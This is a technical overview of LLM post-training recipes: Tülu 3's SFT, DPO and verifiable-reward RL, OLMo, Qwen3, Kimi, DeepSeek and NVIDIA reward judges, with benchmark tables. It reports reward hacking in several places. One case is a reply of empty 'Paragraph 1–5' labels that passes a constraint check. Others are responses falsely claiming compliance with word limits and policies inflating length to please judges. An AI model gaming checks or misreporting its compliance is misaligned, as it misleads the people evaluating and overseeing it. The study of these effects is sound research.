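OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have left much of their post-training undisclosed. The Allen Institute for AI released nearly everything about Tülu 3, the successor to its Tülu 2, including the prompts, training data, code and a copy of the model after each stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), first published that November, describes the recipe, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applies SFT, then DPO, and finally RL with rewards from programs that check the model's outputs.

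Lambert and colleagues coined the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the last stage of Tülu 3's training. Other researchers had already rewarded models for correct maths answers and for code that ran properly. Tülu 3 extended the method to instructions with checkable constraints and made it one stage in training a general assistant.

### Prompts and supervised fine-tuning

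The team chose the skills it wanted to improve, such as maths, coding, safety and following precise instructions, and collected prompts for each. Many prompts came from public datasets, including WildChat. To fill gaps, the team asked GPT-4o to write problems that different people might pose, using about 250,000 invented personas, such as a machine learning researcher. GPT-4o also wrote the maths solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

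Some public datasets contained questions from the benchmarks the team planned to use. One coding dataset overlapped with 70.7% of the problems in HumanEval. The team looked for shared runs of eight words or word pieces and removed either the matching examples or the whole dataset.

The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts. The team selected responses mainly by their source, without scoring them. It kept those written by people or strong models and replaced those from weaker models with new ones from GPT-4o. No reward model filtered this data, but much of it came from commercial models that had already been through preference training.

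The targeted data made a large difference. Training without the persona prompts lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions, from 72.8 to 53.6. Training without the maths data lowered its score on GSM8K, which tests school maths, from 76.2 to 64.1.

### How GPT-4o labelled the preference pairs

For DPO, the team updated the UltraFeedback method by adding newer models to write the responses and having GPT-4o rate them on the same four qualities. It then paired the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one, much as Zephyr's developers had.

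Lambert and colleagues also added 19,444 pairs in which one response came from Tülu 3's own SFT model, about 7% of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, mixing such pairs with pairs from other models gave better results than using only other models' responses.

Nearly 20,000 pairs needed no rating because the way the team built them determined which response was better. The team took a prompt with several constraints, had GPT-4o relax one of them, and used the answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response. For example, if the original prompt asked for exactly three paragraphs, a good answer to a version without that limit might have five.

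The choice of judge mattered surprisingly little. The team labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with five models and trained a model on each set of labels. The average scores ranged from 56.6 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The number of different prompts mattered more. Making extra pairs from the same prompts increased the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs but left the average about the same.

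### Length-normalised DPO and the tests against PPO

Ordinary DPO adds up log-probability changes over all the tokens in a response, so length affects the size of the implicit reward. The version that the team chose divides by the number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

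Here $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 400, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1 nats. Ordinary DPO gives the rejected response twice the implicit reward of the chosen one, only because it is longer, while the normalised version gives both the same reward. The team set $\beta$ to 5, which for a 50-token response gives the same weight as Llama 3's 0.1 does without normalisation.

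Tülu 3 compared several preference-tuning methods on an early SFT model, using the UltraFeedback dataset for each. One was SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

| Method | Settings tried | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 52.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO with a learned reward model | 2 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 57.3 |

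Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model, but the comparison favoured it because the team tried more settings for it than for the other methods. Its six runs scored between 46.8 and 57.3, so it would have looked like the worst method if the team had tried only its lowest-scoring settings.

Lambert and colleagues later compared DPO and PPO more carefully, using the same prompts for both methods and a reward model trained on one of their preference mixes. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's, and PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, or 14 times the machine time. Ivison and colleagues had found a small advantage for PPO earlier that year. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have raised PPO's score, since they trained the reward model only once and didn't try to improve it. They chose DPO for preference training because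 it needed less compute, and kept PPO for the next stage.

### A reward of 10 for a correct answer

The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts of three kinds:

| Prompts | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 7,473 | whether the last number in the response matches the answer |
| MATH, competition maths | 7,500 | whether the extracted final answer matches |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | whether the response meets the constraint, such as a number of paragraphs |

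A response received a reward of 10 if it passed the check and 0 if it failed. The team chose 10 after a few pilot runs and didn't tune it further. As in ordinary RLHF, PPO subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. A response that reached the length limit without finishing received −10, which taught the model to complete its answers.

Even a simple check depends on how the program extracts the answer from the response. For MATH, the program looked in three places because models often didn't follow the requested format. Using this looser method for evaluation raised some models' scores by up to 10 points. With stricter extraction, many correct answers would have received no reward during RLVR, and part of the training would have gone toward teaching the format.

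At 8 billion parameters, RLVR raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4. The team also ran RLVR on an SFT model that hadn't been through DPO. That model reached the same reward on the training problems but drifted further from its starting point, and the stronger starting model usually did better on test problems.

### What the 8B reward model did

The team trained and released a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. They used its weights to initialize PPO's value network, which predicts future reward, but did not use the model to score responses in the final RLVR runs.

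On GSM8K, the team compared starting the value network from a reward model with starting it from the DPO model. Starting from the reward model gave the best GSM8K score and higher averages across all the benchmarks. For the final runs, the team trained the reward model on the preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter DPO model. To save computing power, the team used the same small value network even with the 405-billion-parameter policy.

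In another experiment, the team added the reward model's score to the program's reward. The combined reward did worse on GSM8K than the program's reward alone and made the average across benchmarks noisier. One likely reason is that the program gives every correct response 10. When all the responses to a problem are correct, any difference in reward comes from the reward model, so training favours whatever style the reward model scores highest.

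Tülu 3 scored answers with a program instead of the reward model, but still used the reward model to initialize PPO's value network. GPT-4o's judgements affected the final model in two ways, through the DPO pairs and through the reward model that the team trained on them. The second effect was weaker, because the value network influences which tokens PPO credits but can't give a wrong answer the reward of 10 that a correct answer receives.

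### Stage by stage at 405 billion parameters

The team then applied the recipe to the largest Llama 3.1 model. Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*, a post from the institute, gives the main aim as testing RLVR and its software at this scale. SFT and DPO had already brought GSM8K close to its maximum, and the constraint prompts had helped little in early runs, so RLVR used only the MATH training problems. These were the results after each stage:

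| Benchmark | What it tests | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | factual knowledge | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| PopQA | facts about less familiar subjects | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| BigBenchHard | reasoning | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| MATH | competition maths | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | school maths | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| HumanEval | coding | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ | coding, with more tests | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
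| IFEval | checkable instructions | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | chat, judged by a GPT-4 model | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | average of six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average | | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

SFT produced most of the final model's ability. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the SFT model scored within three points of the final model.

DPO mainly improved chat. It raised the overall average by about 2.2 points before rounding, but nearly 90% of that came from AlpacaEval 2. The average across the other nine benchmarks rose by only 0.3 points. The chat gain is less certain because GPT-4o labelled the training pairs and a related model judged the test. However, AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain much of the gain.

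DPO lowered the 405-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 3.5 points but raised the 8-billion-parameter model's by 10.5. The drop may be partly because GPT-4o rated responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and no program checked that the chosen maths solutions were correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model improved. It may have gained from contrasting responses by much stronger models, from which the larger model had less to learn.

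RLVR raised the MATH score by 7.4 points, which accounts for 70% of its effect on the overall average. More than 5 of those points came within the first 25 training steps. The score was still rising when the team stopped after 75 steps because it ran out of computing power.

### Does RLVR work better on larger models?

Ai2 (2025) reported in its newsletter that RLVR improved MATH more at 405 billion parameters than at the smaller sizes. The scores do fit that description:

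| Model | MATH after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Gain from RLVR | Total gain after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |

But the runs differed in more than size. Nearly half of the gain at 405 billion parameters only recovered what the model had lost during DPO. That run also trained on MATH problems alone, while MATH made up a quarter of the prompts for the smaller models. At 70 billion parameters, the team used a low learning rate, and the KL divergence stayed well below 1, so RLVR hardly changed the model. A fair test of scale would train all three models equally far on the same data.

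### Limits of the stage-by-stage scores

Every stage brought new data as well as a new algorithm, so the differences between rows of a stage table may not be due to the algorithm alone. DPO added GPT-4o's ratings and some prompts that the model hadn't seen in SFT. More SFT on the highest-rated responses might have produced part of the gain, although Zephyr's results suggest otherwise. RLVR added repeated practice on MATH problems, and the team didn't test whether extra SFT on the same problems would have helped as much.

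The gains also depend on the order of the stages. RLVR started from a model that had just lost 3.5 points on MATH during DPO. If RLVR had come directly after SFT, its gain might have been smaller, and a later DPO stage might have undone some of that gain.

Some changes in the table are also small enough to be noise. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT for the 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. This spread doesn't apply directly to DPO and RLVR, which both continue from one chosen SFT model. But they give only one result for each stage at 405 billion parameters, so the 1.6-point rise on AlpacaEval 2 after training on maths alone is hard to interpret.

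The team had also used these benchmarks to make decisions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it chose the RLVR checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval, two of the three benchmarks that RLVR was meant to improve. To check for overfitting, it kept a second set of tests that it didn't look at during development:

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
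| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFEval-OOD (unseen) | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 |

The 70-billion-parameter model gained 9.3 points on MATH after SFT but almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics, partly because of formatting. The models had learned to write maths in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in MATH, and kept using it when the second test didn't call for it. This interfered with both their reasoning and the extraction of their answers.

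The results on instruction following are worse. IFEval-OOD uses 52 constraints that don't appear in IFEval, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, and the final models met them less than 30% of the time. Meta's own Llama 3.1 models had a similar gap between their IFEval and IFEval-OOD scores, so RLVR doesn't seem to be the main cause. But RLVR did little to close the gap, because its training constraints were of the same types as IFEval's.

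### Over-optimisation and safety

RLVR could still over-optimise even though a program gave the reward. With a weaker KL penalty, the models drifted further from their starting point and their average scores usually fell. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, both higher than the final model's scores, but did worse on other tests.

The clearest examples came from prompts with constraints. With a very weak penalty, the model met the constraint without writing anything meaningful. A stronger penalty prevented most of this, but not all. The team's examples of training that had not been over-optimised include a reply to a prompt that asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs separated by dividers. The model replied with the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" and no other text. The program checked only the number of paragraphs,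 so the reply passed.

Safety scores fell during DPO at all three model sizes, and the verifiable rewards weren't designed to correct this. The largest drop was on Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreak prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model resisted 88.3% of them after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR. The safety data in the SFT stage had worked well, but the later stages rewarded helpfulness and correctness more than refusal.

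### Methods that didn't help

The team also tried using a reward model in ways that had worked for other developers. One was online DPO, which trains the policy on pairs of its own new responses, as Qwen2's second stage did. The team trained on maths problems and used a reward model to pick the better response in each pair. GSM8K scores barely changed, and MATH scores fell.

Rejection sampling, which Meta had used for every version of Llama 3, gave only small gains for the compute it required. Lambert and colleagues found that publicly available judges often failed to pick the best response. Rejection sampling worked much better when the judge could also choose the original response, which suggests that many of the new ones were worse. Meta's reward model was trained on a large supply of new human comparisons, so these results are stronger evidence about the judges available to an open project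 than about rejection sampling in general.

Checking preference pairs with a program also helped little. The team generated more than 66,000 pairs for prompts with constraints and kept the roughly 26,000 whose chosen response passed the check. Adding these raised the IFEval score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average. Preference pairs made from the persona maths and coding prompts didn't improve the skills they targeted.

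### OLMo 2 drops the value network

Tülu 3 used Meta's base models, whose pretraining data is not public. The institute also trains its own base models, called OLMo, and publishes their data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the institute applied the Tülu 3 recipe to models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, with permissively licensed data and a longer RLVR stage.

For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team replaced PPO with GRPO, which needs no value network. Lambert and colleagues had suggested this change after their 405-billion-parameter run. It eliminated the last use of Tülu 3's scalar reward model. The recipe still included learned judgement through DPO, but the RL stage now depended only on the policy, a reference model and the checking programs.

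### OLMo 3: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero

In late 2025, the institute released OLMo 3, with 7- and 32-billion-parameter base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of post-trained model. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained by applying RL directly to the base model.

OLMo 3 Think kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The SFT examples contained long chains of reasoning. For DPO, the team built pairs using delta learning, which relies on a clear difference in quality between the two responses. A developer can create that difference by pairing a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. Nobody has to rate the responses, because the stronger model's is assumed to be better. Some labels will be wrong, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

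Ettinger and colleagues found that each of the three stages improved OLMo 3 Think. They argue that DPO taught the model to solve problems it had not learned to solve from SFT alone, and prepared it for RL. DPO had a smaller role in the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, where it mostly improved chat and worsened performance on competition maths.

OLMo 3 extended RLVR beyond maths and constraints to code and general chat. Its RL prompts included tasks with no verifiable answer. A program can't tell whether an open-ended reply is helpful, so a model judge almost certainly scored at least some of these tasks. The team called the whole stage RLVR, but only part of the reward was verifiable.

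OLMo 3 Instruct also went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but the team wanted short, direct answers and good use of external tools. It added examples of function calls to the SFT data and multi-turn conversations to the preference pairs. In Tülu 3, the team had changed the DPO loss to reduce the effect of length. For Instruct, it also controlled the length of the responses in the preference pairs so that DPO would favour concise ones. The model stayed brief during RLVR while its other skills improved.

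After the first release, the team continued Think's RL training for longer and published the result as OLMo 3.1 Think. These are its scores next to those of OLMo 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, all with 32 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | What it tests | OLMo 2 Instruct | OLMo 3.1 Think | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition maths | 49.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 | harder competition maths | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
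| LiveCodeBench v3 | coding | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | checkable instructions | 85.8 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | other checkable instructions | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | chat, judged by a GPT-4 model | 38.0 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| PopQA | facts about less familiar subjects | 37.2 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

OLMo 3.1 Think did much better than its predecessor on almost every benchmark except PopQA. The improvement on IFBench is encouraging after Tülu 3's poor results on unfamiliar constraints. But the gains can't be credited to RLVR alone. The two OLMo models have different base models, and OLMo 3 was trained on instructions and chains of reasoning before post-training began. It also generates far more text before it answers.

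In earlier experiments on models with undisclosed training data, rewards unrelated to correctness sometimes raised benchmark scores as much as correct ones. One explanation is that the base model had already seen the test questions, so almost any training could bring out the answers. To reduce this risk in OLMo 3's RL-Zero models, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the RL prompts and the earlier training data. They then trained separate models on maths, code, instructions and a general mixture. Researchers can use these models to study RLVR without SFT or preference pairs.

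The institute also released the intermediate versions of Think and Instruct. *Represented but misread* (2026) used them, along with those of OLMo 2, to track how post-training changes the way a model reads out information it already represents. Outsiders can run this kind of study on OLMo because they can test the model before and after each stage.

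## 2025: model judges and rubrics for tasks with no checkable answer

Programs can check maths answers and run code, but they can't judge most open-ended requests, such as those for writing or advice. For such requests in 2025, Alibaba kept a scalar reward model in Qwen3, while Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and NVIDIA used language models that write a judgement before giving a score or choosing between responses.

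### Qwen3's four stages and three rewards

Alibaba put its two flagship Qwen3 models, with 235 and 32 billion parameters, through four stages, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes:

1. **Cold start:** SFT on long chains of thought. Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote solutions to problems with known answers or tests. Alibaba removed solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. It kept this stage short to leave RL more room to change how the model reasoned.
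2. **Reasoning RL:** GRPO on 3,995 problems, each paired with a verifier. In 170 steps, the larger model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. **Thinking mode fusion:** more SFT, which taught the model to answer either with or without a chain of thought. The examples with reasoning came from the stage 2 model through rejection sampling.
4. **General RL:** training on more than 20 kinds of task, including chat, instruction-following and tool use, each with its own scoring criteria.

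The last stage used three kinds of reward. Rule-based rewards, which in Alibaba's case were checks by a program, covered formats and precise instructions. For questions with a known answer that could be written in many ways, Alibaba prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score the response against a reference answer. If the reference is "1.5 hours" and the model writes "ninety minutes", a judge can give credit where a text match would not. For requests with no reference answer, Alibaba trained a scalar reward model on human preferences, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

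None of Qwen3's four post-training stages uses DPO. Alibaba had used programs to label DPO pairs for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 it used them to assign rewards during RL. It also kept the scalar reward model in RL. Alibaba doesn't say how many prompts used each type of reward, so readers can't tell how much the scalar model contributed.

According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's later multimodal models used only program checks and language-model judges for rewards in RL. The judges were usually given a reference answer. But Qwen3-Omni was also trained to match the token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter model, so it could have inherited preferences from the scalar reward model that Alibaba used to train those models.

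### Kimi k1.5 compares two ways to check maths

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had already found that written judgements had a large advantage on a narrower task, checking maths answers. Its January report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), points out that a correct answer can take several forms, such as $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$. A program that compares the text would reject one of them.

Moonshot therefore trained two reward models, each on about 800,000 examples, to decide whether an answer was correct. Both took the question, the reference answer and the response as input. One was a scalar model like InstructGPT's, and the other reasoned step by step before judging the answer. In manual spot checks, the scalar model was right 84.4% of the time and the reasoning model 98.5%, so Moonshot used the reasoning model in RL.

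The scalar model misjudged about one answer in 6, and the reasoning model about one in 67. These errors matter a lot in RL because a policy learns to repeat whatever earned a reward, including wrong answers that the checker accepted. Moonshot doesn't say how many answers it checked by hand. The reasoning model's training examples also contained worked explanations, so it had more information to learn from. The result is only weak evidence about judging essays, which have no reference answer.

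Even a perfect checker can reward a lucky guess, so Moonshot excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. It also had a model guess the answer to each remaining question eight times without reasoning, and dropped the question if any guess was right. If each guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, this test removes the question about 90% of the time.

### DeepSeek-GRM: a judge that writes its own principles

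*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) described DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model for general requests. The model reads a prompt and one or more responses. It writes principles that a good response should meet, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

The team built the main version on Google's Gemma 2 27B. They sampled written judgements of responses whose correct ranking they knew, and fine-tuned the model on the judgements that agreed with that ranking. They left out cases where every judgement was right, because these were too easy.

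They then trained the judge with GRPO. It received a reward of 1 if it gave the highest score to the response labeled best, and −1 otherwise. If response B is labeled better than response A, scores of 6 for A and 8 for B earn 1, while a tie at 7 earns −1. A program computes this reward by checking the scores against the preference label, which may be wrong.

The judge averaged 69.9 on four benchmarks when it wrote principles and 67.5 when it did not. But the principles had to be good. In a preliminary test on difficult chat pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.1 with no principles, 75.9 with principles it had written, and 77.8 when the team kept only those that had led to correct verdicts. Filtering this way requires knowing the correct verdict, so the last score shows what good principles could achieve rather than what a developer could expect on new prompts.

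The team also trained a scalar reward model from the same base model, with all the compatible training data:

| Judge | Reward Bench | PPE Preference, user votes | PPE Correctness, checkable answers | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
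| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM's overall lead with one judgement was only 1.3 points. The scalar model was better at predicting user votes and much better at recognising correct answers. Moonshot's models could compare each answer with a reference, while DeepSeek's had to judge correctness without one, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

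A generative judge can also benefit from repeated sampling, because its judgements vary. A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. The DeepSeek-GRM team sampled several judgements and added up the scores. If A receives 7, 8 and 6 and B receives 7, 6 and 7, A wins by 21 to 20, though only one of the three judgements favoured it. On Reward Bench, 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one from a judge with 671 billion parameters.

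For the filtered result, the team trained a separate scalar reward model to predict whether each written judgement was correct, and counted only the half that it rated highest. The best version of DeepSeek's generative judge therefore still used a scalar reward model, but to assess judgements rather than responses.

Liu and colleagues left the use of their judge in RL to future work. Their benchmarks test whether a judge can rank existing responses. A policy in training generates new responses, which may expose errors in the judge that no benchmark covers.

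### How a rubric becomes a number

DeepSeek-GRM chooses its own principles, so it may apply different standards each time. A rubric fixes them in advance. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations, uses a separate rubric for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model marks the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. A common way to combine the marks is

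$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the mark. Dividing by the total of the positive weights gives a perfect response a score of 1.

Suppose a user asks for an email to a landlord about a boiler that stopped working on Monday. The rubric, the weights and both emails here are invented:

| Criterion | Weight | Email A | Email B |
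|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the boiler stopped working on Monday | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asks for a repair by a particular date | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Is polite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Score** | | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Email A asks for a repair "soon, ideally this week", which earns half the mark for a date. Email B is longer and more elegant, but it only says that the boiler is broken, without asking for a date. If these are the only two responses, their average score is about 0.63. GRPO makes the model more likely to produce A, which scored above the average, and less likely to produce B.

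A third email could meet all three criteria but also invent two earlier complaints and say the landlord ignored them. It would score 1.00, the highest of the three. The developer could add a criterion for invented facts with a weight of −2, which would lower the email's score to 0.67 and put it behind Email A. But someone has to notice the fault first, much as a programmer has to think of the right unit test.

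*DR Tulu* argues that concrete criteria reduce judges' biases and make their scores more consistent. OpenAI's propositions for safety training relied on a similar idea but covered whole categories of request. A rubric for a single prompt can be much more specific, but a developer with 50,000 prompts then needs 50,000 rubrics, and a language model usually has to write most of them.

### Kimi K2 judges its own responses

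Moonshot applied rubrics to chat and creative writing in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. Programs provided the rewards for maths, code and many instruction-following tasks. For subjective requests, K2 wrote several responses and then compared them in pairs.

The critic used three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics described qualities that Moonshot wanted in every conversation, such as clarity, natural conversation and objectivity. Prescriptive rubrics banned tricks such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the response was good. Human annotators wrote further rubrics for specific situations. Except where a criterion was mandatory, K2 could weigh the rubrics against its own sense of what made a good response, instead of adding up fixed weights as in the boiler example.

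A model that judges its own responses could reward its own bad habits, so Moonshot gave K2's critic outside evidence. During SFT, it trained K2 to judge using public and internal preference data. During RL, it kept updating the critic with K2's latest responses to problems whose answers a program could check. Moonshot's short account of the model describes these updates as a way to improve the critic's evaluations. For example, if the critic prefers an elegant proof with a wrong answer to a clumsy one with the right answer, the program's result exposes the mistake.

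Moonshot expected this to improve the critic's subjective judgements too. That is plausible for advice that depends on careful reasoning, but less so for poetry, because judging a poem is unlike anything a program can check. The checks also keep the critic up to date as the policy changes. Meta retrained Llama 2's reward models for the same reason, but needed new human comparisons each time.

On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public site where users vote between anonymous responses, based on more than 3,000 votes. It also won 85% of the creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard 2.0, which a language model judges. These results reflect the whole recipe, including pretraining, so they don't show how much the self-judging contributed.

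The rubrics also penalised disclaimers and hedging, and favoured a single clear answer when the user asked for a recommendation. Moonshot warned that K2 might overstate its certainty as a result. K2 could learn to do this without exploiting errors by the critic, because the rubrics themselves rewarded confident answers.

Moonshot found that checking whether responses followed instructions also needed care. A response can claim to be exactly 100 words long when it has 140, and a language-model judge may accept the claim. Moonshot used programs to check whatever could be counted, judges to assess the rest, and a separate check to catch false claims of compliance.

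### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Nemotron 3 Nano

DeepSeek had been moving towards written judgements since V3, a model that it released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the preference data for V3's reward model included the reasoning behind each reward, which helped to reduce reward hacking. For V3.2, launched on 1 December (DeepSeek, 2025), a generative reward model scored general tasks using a separate rubric for each prompt.

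DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, tool use and general requests in a single GRPO stage. Mixing the tasks reduces the risk that the model forgets earlier skills, which can happen when it trains on one after another. For reasoning and tool use, DeepSeek checked results with programs, penalized length and rewarded keeping to one language. The report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, credits the model's performance partly to its RL framework and to more computing power for post-training. It is unclear how much the rubrics for general requests helped, or whether the model that judged them was a version of DeepSeek-GRM.

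NVIDIA preferred a scalar reward model to a prompted language-model judge for Nemotron-4 340B, but it trained a generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025. After SFT and RL with verifiable rewards, NVIDIA trained the policy in a further stage of RL with the generative model as the judge.

NVIDIA built this judge from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained it with RL on human preference data. Given a conversation and two responses, it reasons about the responses' strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks the pair. NVIDIA arranged 16 responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. It also adjusted the rewards to favour shorter responses, since a judge that scores detail highly can train a policy to write needlessly long responses.

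The judge was much larger than the policy, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses roughly a tenth of them for each token. It also had to write out its reasoning for every comparison. A scalar reward model scores a response in one pass, whereas written judgements can make the reward one of the more compute-intensive parts of RL.

### Magistral uses only checkable problems

Mistral AI avoided the need for a model judge in RL by leaving out open-ended tasks. It trained Magistral Medium, its first reasoning model, only on maths and coding problems and released it in June 2025. Programs checked maths answers against known answers, and compiled and tested the code. A response received a reward of 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 for a correct solution, with small adjustments for length and for answering in the user's language.

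RL with verifiable rewards raised the model's AIME 2024 score from about 27% to 74%. Mistral also reported that instruction-following, tool use and image understanding stayed the same or improved, although it hadn't trained on them at this stage.

Magistral Medium started from Mistral Medium 3, which could already hold a conversation. Mistral hasn't said what judged Medium 3's responses during its post-training. Magistral shows that a developer can teach reasoning without a learned judge in the RL loop, but it doesn't show whether the same approach can train a whole assistant.

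### Can a policy fool a written judgement?

Reward hacking often starts with style, such as unnecessary length, headings or bullet points. *RM-R1* (2025) compared scalar reward models with ones that reason before choosing, on a test in which style can help or mislead the judge. In the hard pairs, the worse answer is the more elaborate one, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Type | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Average score |
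|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 89.0 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B reward model | scalar | 81.0 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| RM-R1, 7B, from Qwen-Instruct | written reasoning | 79.2 | 59.7 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | written reasoning | 89.5 | 76.7 | 83.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and the smallest RM-R1 model in the table have almost the same average, but Skywork's accuracy falls by 42 points when style favors the worse response, compared with about 20 for RM-R1. On hard pairs, Skywork does worse than guessing. This suggests that written reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to style. But the models also had different training data, and the test used fixed responses, so it doesn't show how either model would perform when a policy is trained to maximize its scores.

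*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) did use the two kinds of reward in RL. It trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended prompts from WildChat, with rewards from either a scalar model or another copy of Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a judge. All three reward models had 8 billion parameters:

| Reward during RL | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
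|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.1 | 65.1 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| Athene, scalar | 70.9 | 71.2 | 25.4 | 57.9 |
| Skywork V2, scalar | 68.6 | 72.3 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B, written | 71.4 | 77.1 | 32.7 | 61.9 |

The prompted judge, which was never trained as a reward model, gave the best result on every test. Its lead on hard prompts was larger than the margins of error. On AlpacaEval, however, its lead over the Athene run fell from 5.9 points to 0.5 when scores were adjusted for length, which suggests that the policy had learned to write longer answers. Language models also judge both benchmarks, and they may share the training judge's preferences. The experiment is good evidence that a prompted judge can train a strong chat model, but weak evidence that it resists reward hacking.

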